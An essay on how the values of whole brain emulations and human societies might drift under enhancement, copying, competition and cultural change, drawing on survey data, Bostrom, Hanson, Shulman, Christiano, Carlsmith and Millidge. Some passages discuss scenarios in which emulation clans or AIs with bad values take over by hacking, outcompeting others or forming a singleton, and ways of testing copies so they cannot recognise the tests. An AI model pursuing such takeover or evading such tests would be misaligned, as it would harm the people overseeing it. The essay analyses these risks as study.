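A new body or a virtual home would change an emulation's values only if those values depend on its continuing experiences as well as its brain's wiring. Some probably do. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, mention three things that may change adults' values: upheavals such as war or economic crisis, physical decline, and events such as marriage, parenthood or retirement. Emulations need not decline physically, so one source of change would disappear. But moving into a computer would be a bigger upheaval than most people go through.

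Engineers could reduce value drift by giving the emulation a simulated body that gets hungry and tired, and a virtual copy of its home town. But the emulation might ask them to switch hunger off, and after fifty years without hunger, it might find it harder to care about people who are hungry. Nobody has lived like this, so it is unclear how large the effect would be.

Whether an emulation kept its values would also depend on who chose its surroundings. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that measured the values of English police trainees before their training and nine months after it. The results suggested that this kind of training mostly strengthens values in people who already hold them. An emulation that chose its own surroundings might therefore strengthen the values it already had, while one whose employer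 chose them might not.

### Centuries of experience

Long-term surveys give some idea of how fast adults' values change. Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They measured how much each person cared about nine kinds of value, such as security, pleasure, achievement and kindness, relative to the other eight. They then checked whether the people who cared most about a given value in one survey still did in a later one. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, and 0 would mean that earlier answers did not help predict later ones. The average correlation was 0.53 between one survey and the next, and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

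Noise probably explains much of why these correlations are low. The surveys were two years apart on average. If real changes in people's values had reduced the correlation to 0.53 in that time, and had continued at the same rate, the correlation after twelve years would be 0.53^6, or about 0.02, far below the observed 0.44. More likely, people answer a little differently on different days, which lowers every correlation by about the same proportion. Lasting change would then account only for the fall from 0.53 to 0.44 over the ten extra years, or about 1.9% a year.

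A loss of 1.9% a year matters little over a career, but it adds up to a large change over several centuries. If it continued at the same rate, the correlation, corrected for noise, would be only 0.15 after a hundred years. However, the Dutch figures fit equally well with a correlation that levels off at 0.5, as it would if some of the differences between people's values never changed.

| Years | Correlation if the loss continues | Correlation if it levels off at 0.5 |
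|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The two columns are almost the same at twelve years, so the Dutch survey can't tell us which is right.

People's values also seem to change less as they get older. Leijen and colleagues compared how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The average correlation was 0.48 for Millennials, the youngest group, and 0.64 for baby boomers. Smallenbroek and colleagues found that change continues well into adulthood, though more slowly than in childhood and adolescence. One of their two German surveys followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years from an average age of 28. The other followed 19,566 members of the general population for 26 years from an average age of 21. All the values they measured changed up to the age of 40. People came to care more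 about others and about order and tradition, and less about power and success.

Whether an emulation would settle down in the same way depends on why people do. If people settle because their brains become less plastic with age, an emulation of a 25-year-old that never aged might keep changing at a 25-year-old's pace for centuries. If they settle because they have found a job, a partner and a routine, an emulation could settle too, at least until its circumstances changed. Values would drift very far over a long life only if the brain stayed plastic, new experiences kept coming, and human nature did little to pull values back towards where they started.

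The surveys could also miss the kind of loss that Bostrom fears. If everyone came to care less about friendship by the same amount, everyone would keep the same rank and the correlation would stay at 1. Surveys this long are also very rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) identifies only these Dutch and German projects as taking a true lifespan approach, and says other studies of adults have covered between three months and three years.

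### Making minds smarter

Some people argue that nobody could make emulations much more intelligent without also changing what they want. To keep an emulation's preferences constant, engineers would need to be able to tell when they had changed, and nobody has a good theory of what human preferences are. Rules of thumb that work for ordinary people might fail for minds unlike any that have existed. Engineers would therefore have to leave emulations about as intelligent as they were, or improve them and let their preferences drift. The drift might stop once emulations became wise enough to work out what they wanted and protect it, but by then they would no longer want what humans want, and would have no reason to change back.

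This is true only if the parts of the brain that think are so entangled with the parts that produce desires that engineers can't improve one without disturbing the other. They may well be. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, compares the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it. She adds that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

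But some improvements require no editing. Faster hardware, for example, would let an emulation get more thinking done with the same brain. People also differ greatly in intelligence but seem to differ much less in whether they love their children, so moderate improvements might leave basic values alone. There is some evidence that other priorities would shift. In the Dutch survey, highly educated people cared more about achievement and less about security and conformity than others did, although this may be mostly because people with those priorities are more likely to go to university.

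The argument gives us a reason to be unsure whether enhancement would preserve values. It doesn't show that any change would be large or for the worse. A more intelligent emulation might better understand what it had wanted all along. But neither the emulation nor its engineers could easily tell whether enhancement had clarified its values or replaced them.

### Why a world of emulations might not last

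Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman argue that a world of emulations would soon turn into something else. Salamon presented their argument at AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), where both worked at the time, lists the talk as joint work.

They give several reasons. If human researchers can design an artificial general intelligence, emulated researchers can design one faster, so the emulation era would end in advanced AI unless somebody permanently stopped the research. Engineers could try out changes to emulated brains, much as evolution does, and immediately copy any that worked to all the available hardware. A single clan of copies might take over by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. If competition continued long enough, values could disappear in the way Bostrom describes. Salamon thinks the lasting outcomes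 are extinction, totalitarianism, and an explosion of machine intelligence, whether or not people control it.

AI is now so far ahead of emulation that emulated researchers may never have the chance to invent advanced AI, but the other reasons don't depend on which technology comes first.

Salamon still thinks emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, partly because it could give careful people more time. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a country had a similar lead in emulation and could run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand years to design safety measures. But that is also a very long time for their own values to drift. They would have to prevent this, perhaps by saving a copy of a mind at its best and returning to it whenever the mind starts to feel differently, a technique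 Salamon also mentions. She notes that a Big Brother could use the same technique to keep people's goals as he wanted them.

### Choosing whom to copy

Employers could change the population's values through selection alone only if the people available for scanning differed in their values and the traits employers wanted were more common among people with some values than others.

Both seem likely, and employers could find very unusual people without editing anyone. If one person in ten thousand would happily work for an hour and then be deleted, there would be about 800,000 such people in the world, and employers might need only a few hundred. Selection could also favour better values. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon suggests using what psychologists already know about people to choose good candidates in advance.

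Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies who are willing to die for their group's aims. Part of their advantage comes from a practice Hanson also describes, in which a firm runs a well-rested copy for a short task and then deletes it. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold.

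The group might gain an even bigger advantage from experiments. It could teach a million copies of one member in different ways, use the best learners as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test changes modelled on drugs or brain surgery in the same way. Most of these changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Copies that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

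Suppose it costs $1 to run an emulation for an hour, and a self-interested emulation earns exactly that. If a member of a superorganism can do $1.20 worth of work in the same hour, the group profits from each new copy. It will keep adding copies until hardware prices rise or wages fall enough that the self-interested emulation can no longer cover its costs. A country could ban such groups, but if its economy could double in weeks, it might soon be much weaker than a country that allowed them.

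The founders of a superorganism need not be fanatics. In a 2009 survey, philosophers were asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one somewhere else. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see deleting a copy made that morning as no worse than forgetting a day. Even a founder who cared only about her own future selves would want them to care about each other, because if she cares equally about the two people she is about to become, she will not want either to put itself first.

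### Keeping copies loyal

A superorganism could take extensive measures to keep its members' values fixed. Before relying on a saved mind, it could give copies of that mind psychological tests, put them in staged situations and inspect their software directly. A copy restored from the saved version would have no memory of earlier tests, so it could not learn to recognise them. Once the superorganism trusted that version, it could run as many copies as it liked and soon replace each one, before experience changed the copy's loyalties. A million copies that each work for a day have about 2,700 years of experience between them, but if the superorganism deletes them all, none of that experience affects the saved version.

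However, Shulman expects the group to save new versions after copies have learned something useful, and each new version might have slightly different values as well as new skills. Testers would catch only the changes they thought to look for, and any flaw they missed would then be in every copy.

Shulman argues that a government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one reliable person, and use them to uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. He expects such groups to make it easier to form a singleton, which could end the unrestrained competition that Bostrom fears but might itself have terrible values. Until one formed, he argues, competition would push every group to adopt changes that raised output, even at some risk of insanity or altered values.

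Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines a conflict in which whoever strikes first destroys the enemy but loses 90% of their own population to retaliation. People who want to live would dread this, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies. He concludes that our best chance may be to select, test and raise the first emulations carefully, so that the groups descended from them keep more of our values.

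### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson replies that shared values take more effort to maintain than Shulman assumes. Teams and firms share values more than nations do, which suggests that agreement is hard to maintain in large groups. A mind may not keep its values in a small file that a group can copy into every member. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge too, and the differences might be hard to find and remove.

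Hanson also thinks a group would innovate much less if all its members were short-lived copies of one mind. Copies that had learned different jobs might be impossible to merge, so the group might have to settle for one version that was fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already made humans good at working in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken another trait, such as mental agility.

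Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Such deals would favour people who accept them peacefully, but he thinks this selection would be much weaker than what a superorganism needs. Emulations would need courts anyway to protect them from other people's copies, so enforcing contracts among copies of the same person would cost little more. He expects workers trained for the same range of tasks to be copies of one person and to cooperate a little better as a result, but he sees no reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

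This is a strong reply to the idea that one superorganism would end up running everything, but a weaker one to the idea that copying would change the population's values, because even mild selection works quickly when copying is fast. If 1% of emulations accept deletion calmly and leave 10% more copies than the others in each round, they will make up half the population after about 48 rounds, or less than seven weeks at one round a day.

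Hanson doubts that a mind keeps its values in something like a small file. If values are instead spread throughout the mind, engineers can't protect them by leaving one part alone, which also makes enhancement look riskier.

One of Hanson's readers points out that members of a superorganism could have quite different tastes, friends and beliefs, as long as they put the group's needs, as its leaders expressed them, ahead of their own lives. Selection for superorganisms would therefore act most directly against the wish to keep living and to make one's own decisions. Other values might survive if they did little to hinder the group.

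## Does competition destroy human values or produce them?

Competition removes a value only if holding it puts someone at a disadvantage. Some people think very few values have to be a disadvantage, because minds with very different aims can compete in the same way. Others think certain values would be a handicap however cleverly their holders pursued them. A more optimistic view is that competition produced kindness and play in the first place and might do so again.

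### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a contest between humans and AIs with bad values. The assumption is that whatever such an AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning its holders can decide later how to use it.

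The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use the same strategy. Both players can't win, so no such strategy exists.

In a contest for resources, stealing a strategy means copying whatever works. A clan of emulations that ultimately wants a universe full of music would therefore act much like one that wants a universe full of paperclips. Both would work long hours, save their earnings, copy their best workers and look for useful allies. You could tell them apart only when they spent what they had. Since a clan's values would have no effect on how many copies it made, the selection term in Price's equation would be zero, and competition would leave the mix of values unchanged. Bostrom's eudaemonic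 agents lose ground because they spend resources on play and art during the contest. They could keep up by saving those resources until it was over.

Animals don't compete like this, for two reasons. They rarely plan far ahead, so an animal that wanted something other than food, safety and young would leave fewer young. Parents also pass on their values unreliably. A composer who has ten children so that the world will contain more music may find that none of them care about music. Emulations could plan as well as people do, and their copies would start with exactly the same values, so natural history may be a poor guide to what competition among them would do.

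Saving is pointless if the contest never ends. A race to claim space might end, because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. People who wanted music could send out probes with instructions to race like everyone else's and to start making music once there was nothing left to claim. The instructions would take up very little of a probe's memory, and if they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be less than four days behind after travelling ten billion light years at close to the speed of light.

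### Values that can't wait

This argument applies only to people willing to wait. Christiano made a similar point in 2013. According to *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of his earlier argument, he wrote that natural selection favors patience and that preferences about what happens to oneself will eventually die off.

That would be an enormous change in values. A mother wants to watch her own daughter grow up, and owning a galaxy where other people's daughters will grow up in ten billion years is no substitute. Friendship and most kinds of play are like this too. An emulation might avoid this problem by storing copies of itself and its daughter for someone to revive when the race is over, but the minds that ran the race would still have missed these experiences.

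Christiano thought that patient people would mostly use the future well, because he found their values only modestly worse than his own. The critique is that fanatics can be patient too. It uses the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(f − F), where x is a group's share of the population, f is its growth rate and F is the population's average growth rate. A group that grows faster than average therefore gains share. In one example, patient altruists start with 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start with 0.2% and grow at 1.8, and everyone else thinks only about the short term and grows at 1. The altruists' share reaches 20% after about eight periods, then falls as the growing share of fanatics pushes the average above 1.5. By period 20 the altruists are back to about 1% and the fanatics have nearly all the rest.

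The rates are invented, and the critique concedes that no fanatical group is likely to outgrow the altruists forever. More usefully, it explains why fanatics might grow faster. They recruit with simple stories and fear, especially in bad times, and they are less likely to hesitate before doing something drastic. An altruist can copy a fanatic's investments, but she would become less careful if she also copied his certainty.

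The computer engineer Wei Dai raised related objections in comments on Christiano's 2019 post. He argued that people may care less about the distant future now than they would after reflection. If humans and AIs each hold half of all resources, and the humans spend half of theirs on the present while the AIs save everything, the humans will enter the long contest with a third of what is left. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which is correct as long as people don't keep spending. Dai answered that losing much of the universe once would be bad enough. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complicated for them to understand. Christiano hopes that a trustworthy AI could gather resources for them and leave them in control of the results.

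Christiano meant strategy stealing as an assumption for the sake of argument, Dai thought it made more sense as a goal, and neither treats it as a forecast.

### Races that agreement could stop, and rivals it couldn't

In July 2025 Carlsmith gave a talk called "Can goodness compete?", and he discusses it further in a podcast interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*. He thinks biological humans will have no hope of competing as workers once machines can do everything better, but that this doesn't settle whether human values can compete. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, their values direct the guard's work. In the same way, AIs or emulations might compete on behalf of people who can't.

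Carlsmith then separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is a race that leaves everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both rather spend the money on something else, and colonists racing for galaxies might burn most of what they found as fuel, which they would all regret. Everyone involved would welcome an enforceable agreement. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this problem because he expects advanced civilisations to be better at bargaining and keeping their commitments.

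An agreement to slow down won't work if one side prefers to race. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a galaxy gets you to the next one 1% sooner. Someone who wants paperclips would regret the waste as much as someone who wants music, so the two could agree to slow down. Locusts lose nothing they care about by burning the galaxy. Their rivals can either copy them and have little left to enjoy, or hold back and fall behind.

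How far the music lovers fall behind depends on how much speed the locusts gain from waste. Suppose two civilisations set out at the same time from stars a distance D apart, fly straight past each other's territory, and claim every star they reach first. If one is k times as fast as the other, the slower one gets a ball of radius kD/(k² − 1), and the faster one gets everything outside it. With a distance of ten light years and an advantage of 1%, the radius is about 500 light years, which is a small part of the Milky Way. With an advantage of one part in a trillion, it is five trillion light years, far larger than the region anyone could ever reach, so the two would share the reachable universe almost equally. Music lovers would therefore do well if their only handicap were a few extra instructions, but terribly if wasting galaxies made locusts noticeably faster. Carlsmith says he is not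 an expert on the physics.

He lists other ways in which strategy stealing could fail. People with scruples won't lie, cheat or steal, but some of their rivals will. The most efficient way of running a society might cause a great deal of suffering, and people who care about suffering couldn't adopt it without defeating their own purpose. They may also have frail biological humans to protect. Some values may be easier to persuade people to adopt. And a group that doesn't mind what its successors value doesn't have to use resources on preventing drift, which for emulations might include the loyalty tests Shulman describes.

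Liberal democracies have outcompeted many of their rivals, which is some evidence that decent societies can compete well. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith says this evidence covers only a couple of centuries and a small range of political systems.

Someone in the audience at his talk raised a better objection, that many of these handicaps could affect bad agents as easily as good ones. Carlsmith admitted that he was cheating a little, because he could choose the rival from every possible set of values, and locusts that nobody creates are no threat. But he also suspects that selection makes ordinary minds somewhat more like locusts. A mind that comes to want growth for its own sake, like the lawyer who ended up caring more about work than about the family it was for, may have a small advantage over one that still remembers what the growth was for.

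### Would a world of locusts be worthless?

Carlsmith now regrets the word "locust", because it makes the rival sound like a pest before anyone has asked what it would be like. Real locusts are stupid, but anything that won a contest for the universe would have to build excellent spaceships and solve new problems faster than its competitors, so its world would contain great minds and extensive knowledge.

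It is less clear how much else we would recognise. Locusts would be conscious if every mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, but nobody knows whether every such mind is. They might cooperate with useful partners, though Carlsmith sees less reason to expect them to be kind to the weak. He points out that missiles aren't especially beautiful, which counts against the view some people hold that beauty is simply good design, as in a gazelle. Still, a world of locusts might be as varied as an ecosystem, and we might feel about it roughly as we feel about nature, which also has good and bad sides. He concludes that unrestrained competition could plausibly turn out so badly that we shouldn't just let it happen.

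Some moral realists hope that such clever minds would discover what is truly good and act on it. Carlsmith thinks this hope might fail even if moral truths exist and knowing them motivates people. He compares morality to an imaginary branch of mathematics in which wrong answers make you more powerful. Selection for intelligence would generally favour minds that are good at mathematics, but strong enough selection for power would favour minds that get that one branch wrong.

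### Values that are easy to pass on

In *Outside Views and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, an online discussion, Wei Dai describes an advantage for people who think their values are easy to put into a machine. For example, someone who wants to turn the universe into matter that feels as much pleasure as possible can give that goal to a new kind of AI as soon as one appears. Someone who cares about friendship, justice and good jokes has to find out first whether the AI shares those values, and by then the other person is ahead. People who care only about short-term rewards such as academic fame won't wait either, because they don't much mind what happens to their values later. If the people who don't wait gain influence this way, society's values would drift through selection alone, without anyone changing their mind.

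Dai thought only a singleton could prevent this. Christiano replied that drift and the need for a singleton were mostly separate problems, because the difficulty was in passing on values that are hard to write down, and people might find a way to do that without a single world authority. He later conceded that a singleton would help by blocking the technology's use, as it would with any risky technology, but he didn't see why it had to be the only solution.

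Emulation would remove part of the handicap. Copying a mind copies everything it values, including things it could never put into words, so a love of friendship would be as easy to pass on as a love of pleasure. The handicap would return once engineers started improving emulations, because nobody could easily tell whether a mind's values had survived an upgrade. Suppose there are two equal clans, and a month of using each new upgrade leaves a clan 20% larger than it would otherwise be. One clan uses every upgrade immediately. The other tests each one for a month first, and so falls behind by a factor of 1.2 each time. After ten upgrades, the careful clan's share has dropped from 50% to 14%, even though it has adopted every upgrade too.

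Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, selection will favour one value over all others, and our descendants will consciously and simply value having more descendants. Like Bostrom, he thinks evolution has so far given people a jumble of desires that led to children, not a plain wish for descendants. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argues that a mind with the plain wish could work out how to get descendants in unfamiliar surroundings, where old habits might mislead it.

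He thinks this would be true in almost any society. If mobs punished nonconformists, selection would favour people who pleased the mob in order to leave descendants. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at gaining influence over it. It also doesn't help if something you like is spreading. Even if you make the colour purple very popular, eventually hardly anyone will be promoting it if you and people like you leave fewer successors than your rivals.

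A reader of *On Evolved Values* adds that "more descendants" is too simple a description of what selection favours. Genes also spread through relatives, and the traits selection favours in minds without genes will depend on how those minds reproduce. Among emulations, selection might favour the self-sacrifice that Shulman expects of superorganisms.

If strategy stealing works, it also casts doubt on Hanson's prediction. A clan that ultimately wants music has good reason to want many descendants now, provided they love music too. It would behave like a clan that wanted descendants for their own sake, so selection wouldn't favour either. The second clan would have an advantage only if the music lovers tended to stop multiplying too early, or if the contest never ended. Hanson allows in *On Evolved Values* that there may be many equilibria, and that in some, maximising reproduction might serve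 other values. He doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long. He sees no way out except stopping evolution, and he doesn't think that would be worth it.

### The case that competition produced our values

AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for nearly the opposite conclusion in a keynote talk in San Diego in December 2025. He was answering fears like Bostrom's, applied to a world with huge numbers of AIs. Millidge pointed out that living things have competed fiercely for resources for most of their history, and that this competition produced us.

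He starts with plankton, which are very diverse even though they live in fairly uniform water and compete for the same sunlight, where you might expect one best kind to replace all the others. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be good at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others. When one species becomes very common, the rest also benefit from specialising in countering it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

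Millidge explains our values in a similar way. Affection helps animals that do better with allies, while play and curiosity make them explore and learn. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy helps a group resist any member who is becoming powerful enough to ignore the others. Many other mammals seem to have versions of these drives, so he doubts they are unique to humans. Human cultures then added ideas such as duty, charity and justice, which help larger groups cooperate. He doesn't think a period without competition would do as much good as competition does, because values that drift at random mostly drift towards things nobody would want.

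In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith disputes the idea that we should trust competition because it made us. He imagines a series of fish in which each creates a bigger fish that will eat it. A middle-sized fish may be glad that the process got as far as middle-sized fish, but it has no reason to want the process to continue. The example shows that gratitude for past competition is a bad argument for more of it. It doesn't address Millidge's other evidence, that cooperation has evolved independently many times and so might well evolve again.

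Millidge doesn't expect it to evolve everywhere. He gives six conditions:

1. Many agents have roughly equal power, so that others can band together against any one of them.
2. They can gain by trading and working together.
3. Cheating is possible, so they need ways to prevent it.
4. They deal with each other repeatedly and remember who behaved badly.
5. They can communicate well enough to coordinate.
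6. They can't calculate the best thing to do in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

### Would emulations meet the conditions?

Emulations could trade and talk to each other at least as easily as we can, but they might have fewer repeated dealings, because many might live for only an hour. Suppose two partners earn 3 each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat, while a cheat earns 5 from an honest partner, who gets nothing. If they meet only once, cheating always earns more. Suppose instead that after each meeting there is a probability p that they will meet again, and that neither will ever trust a cheat again. Honesty then earns 3 per meeting, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). Cheating earns 5 once and 1 per meeting after that, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Honesty does at least as well if p is at least one half.

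An emulation that will be deleted in an hour has few future dealings that a betrayal could harm, but its clan, the group of all copies of the same person, has many. These copies are so alike that people could infer a lot about all of them from one copy's betrayal. Clans would therefore have a strong reason to copy people who were honest even in their last hour, and reputation might matter more among emulations than it does among us.

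Equal power is much harder to count on, because a successful emulation could quickly become a million copies. Millidge suggests that ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to send out generals who might want the throne for themselves. A ruler who could send copies of himself would have less reason to fear this. Millidge thinks such cooperation between copies could lead to "super-minds", which resemble Shulman's superorganisms, and perhaps eventually to a singleton. However, parts of a super-mind might start reproducing for their own benefit, as cancer cells do, and Hanson's doubts about keeping large groups of copies in agreement apply here too. A clan could also be stronger than any other clan but weaker than all of them together, which would give the others good reason to form a coalition against it.

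Even if the clans were evenly matched, biological humans would be far weaker than any of them. One commenter on Millidge's talk observes that people have learned to be good to others of similar power, but that our treatment of other species is not encouraging.

If emulations could read each other's minds, cheating might become impossible. Millidge thinks such a world could be extremely cooperative and perhaps better than ours. But trust, loyalty and righteous anger would be much less useful there, so competition might no longer preserve them.

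Emulations would probably meet the condition about limited calculation at first, since they would have to pay for every second of thought out of subsistence wages and would start with their originals' ordinary scruples. Another commenter argues that this wouldn't protect what matters. Everyone has thousands of habits that they adopted because they were useful, such as using a type of appointment calendar, and even the dullest person drops one when something else works better. Someone who is friendly only out of this kind of habit will betray you when it benefits them, just a little later than someone who calculates every move. Real friendship means caring about a friend for her own sake, and people do this because evolution built it into them, not because they worked out that it would be useful.

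In his reply, Millidge largely accepts the point. He says competition can produce goodness, and did in our case, but doesn't do so systematically. He thinks competing minds may often learn to cooperate, but their cooperation might not include humans or involve the values we think of as good.

Emulations have an advantage over other artificial minds here because they would start with the built-in kind of affection. Competition would not have to produce that affection again, as long as it did not remove it.

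### What the answer depends on

Strategy stealing works only if the contest ends while people who want something other than growth still have resources to spend. If the contest never ends, they must either postpone what they value, such as music, forever or slowly lose their share by spending on it. The contest could end when there is nothing left to claim, provided that defending territory takes few resources. It could end much earlier if the competitors agreed on limits.

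For emulations, the more urgent question is how easily engineers could separate a person's skills from traits such as affection and curiosity. The tangled wiring that would make minds risky to enhance might also protect these traits. If employers can't get the skills without the traits, competition will preserve a good deal of human nature however long it lasts. If they can, some clan will try to gain an advantage by removing affection, which will survive only where it is still useful. Nobody knows enough about the brain to say which is true. The answer may not matter for the first emulations, because people will probably be able to copy a brain before they understand it well enough to remove anything.

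## How the values of whole societies change

Whole societies have changed their values many times. Hanson thinks competition between cultures used to weed out harmful changes and now hardly does. Garfinkel thinks that technology and economics drive most long-run change and that values largely follow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them, and that AI could end that dependence. Evidence is easier to find for societies than for emulations, because demographers and pollsters have measured some of the relevant changes for decades.

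### Competition between cultures

Hanson thinks humans outdid other animals mainly by copying each other. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he separates habits that one person can change from norms that a whole culture has to share. A farmer can try a new plough, and her neighbours can copy her if it works, but she can't decide by herself what counts as a marriage, or whether people may sell their organs, which Hanson says only Iran allows. Such norms can improve only if they vary between cultures and the cultures with better norms win. He compares this to companies, where an employee can't ignore the rules about paperwork, so a bad rule may last until the firm loses business to a competitor with a better one.

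Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean change in shared norms that this competition no longer corrects. He pictures each culture as a point and imagines a moving region that contains the ways of life that would let a culture survive and grow. Some points will keep up with the region if there are many points, if both the points and the region move slowly, and if points that stray soon die and make room for others. He argues in *Our Big Oops* that these conditions held three hundred years ago but no longer do.

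| | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred nations, whose elites share one culture |
| Pace of outside change | Population doubles about every thousand years | World economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Attitude to changing norms | Reluctance | Admiration for activists who change them |
| Fate of a culture that goes wrong | War, famine or disease destroys it and its neighbours take over | It survives, though it may have fewer children |

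Having more cultures can make it more likely that at least one survives. Suppose every culture has a one in ten chance of ruining itself in any century. A single world culture would have a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years. If there were ten cultures, and the survivors resettled the land of any that failed, the chance of all ten failing in any given century would be one in ten billion. This assumes that they fail independently, so most of the advantage disappears if they all copy the same mistake.

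Hanson's earlier description of values as a random walk seemed to conflict with his forecast that poverty would bring back farmers' norms. He now says both kinds of change happen. Some norms wander unpredictably, while others return to people's natural inclinations once nothing holds them back, like the forager habits he thinks wealth has revived. The theory is therefore hard to test by the direction of change, since it allows almost any direction. Its more distinctive claim is that many of the changes are maladaptive, meaning they make a culture less likely to last. Hanson suspects that mental illness, drug addiction, overcomplicated law and excessive spending on medicine are signs of this, but he thinks the clearest sign is falling fertility.

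Emulations would meet only some of his conditions. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he expects subsistence wages to make selection much stronger, because poverty, disease and war could destroy emulations' cultures as they once destroyed human ones. But cheap travel and communication would push emulations towards a single culture, and he sees no reason to expect them to admire activists any less than we do.

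### What falling fertility shows

Hanson is right that fertility is falling. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility has fallen below the level needed to replace the population, for the first time in history. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the world's population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the world rate at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 around 1990. The economists found a downward trend in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, with no clear sign of it ending in any of them, according to the Russian news site pln-pskov.ru. Chamie (2026), in *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*, reports that the US rate has reached a record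 low of 1.6.

The decline has reached countries with little in common. In 2025 the fertility rate was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran. Mexico's rate of 1.51 was lower than the 1.57 among non-Hispanic white women in the United States, although Mexico's income per person is 28% of the American level. According to the Chinese outlet Red Star News, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think very rich countries may end up with the world's highest fertility, though still below replacement. This is roughly what Hanson's theory would predict if people everywhere were copying the same elites.

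But other causes could produce the same pattern. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026) lists several that demographers favour, including contraception, longer schooling for women, later marriage and the cost of housing. Some of these need not involve a change in values. As in Bostrom's account, contraception lets people satisfy the same desires with fewer births. Similarly, a couple who want three children may have only one because they can't afford a larger home.

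Hanson says he found about half a dozen cultural trends that reduce fertility. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence for so many trends to do this unless something had gone wrong with culture itself. However, they might have a common cause, such as contraception or the growing need for education.

Governments have had little success raising fertility with money. South Korea has reportedly spent about $270 billion over sixteen years without stopping the decline, which suggests that cost is not the only reason people are having fewer children. Other schemes are too small to provide much evidence. China, for example, pays about $500 a year for each child under three, or $1,500 in all, which is a tiny part of the cost of raising a child.

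Another possibility is that selection on culture is still strong but no longer favours large families. Ideas can spread between people who aren't related. Someone who spends her twenties studying and her thirties in a prominent job may influence many people and have one child, so the ideas that led her to live this way could spread even as the population shrank. In that case "drift" would be a misleading name. Hanson could reply that competition between cultures used to eliminate ideas like these and is now too weak to do so, but he would then be describing two kinds of selection that favour different ideas, rather than an absence of selection.

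Differences in fertility between groups could still change the world's values in the long run. Minval Politika, a news site in Azerbaijan, notes that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick make an exception for Israel's Jewish population, whose fertility has not collapsed. Hanson says the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, have both been doubling every twenty years. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group like this, and everyone else has 1.6 children per woman, below the 2.1 needed to keep their numbers steady. With generations of 30 years, the group grows 2.8-fold each generation while the rest shrink to 76% of their previous number. The group would make up half the population after about 160 years. This is selection, as with the Hutterites, but the calculation assumes that the children stay in the group and go on having large families. That assumption becomes harder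 to believe as the group takes over cities, universities and governments.

Whether that outcome would be bad depends on the values used to judge it. Hanson fears that open inquiry would not survive it. His interviewer is less worried, and says in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* that the Amish way of life seems fine to him and that people who wanted to preserve a love of truth through a dark age could found something like monasteries.

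The interviewer also doubts Hanson's prediction that innovation will nearly stop once the population shrinks. Hanson relies on growth models in which new ideas depend on the number of people. Charles Jones, who wrote the paper Hanson cites, says its results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd, a leading scholar of cultural evolution, thinks research institutions have made progress less dependent on population, and says he would worry more if there were only 100,000 people left. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would solve the problem. He doubts it will come within the 50 to 100 years he thinks we have, but that view of AI progress already looks too pessimistic.

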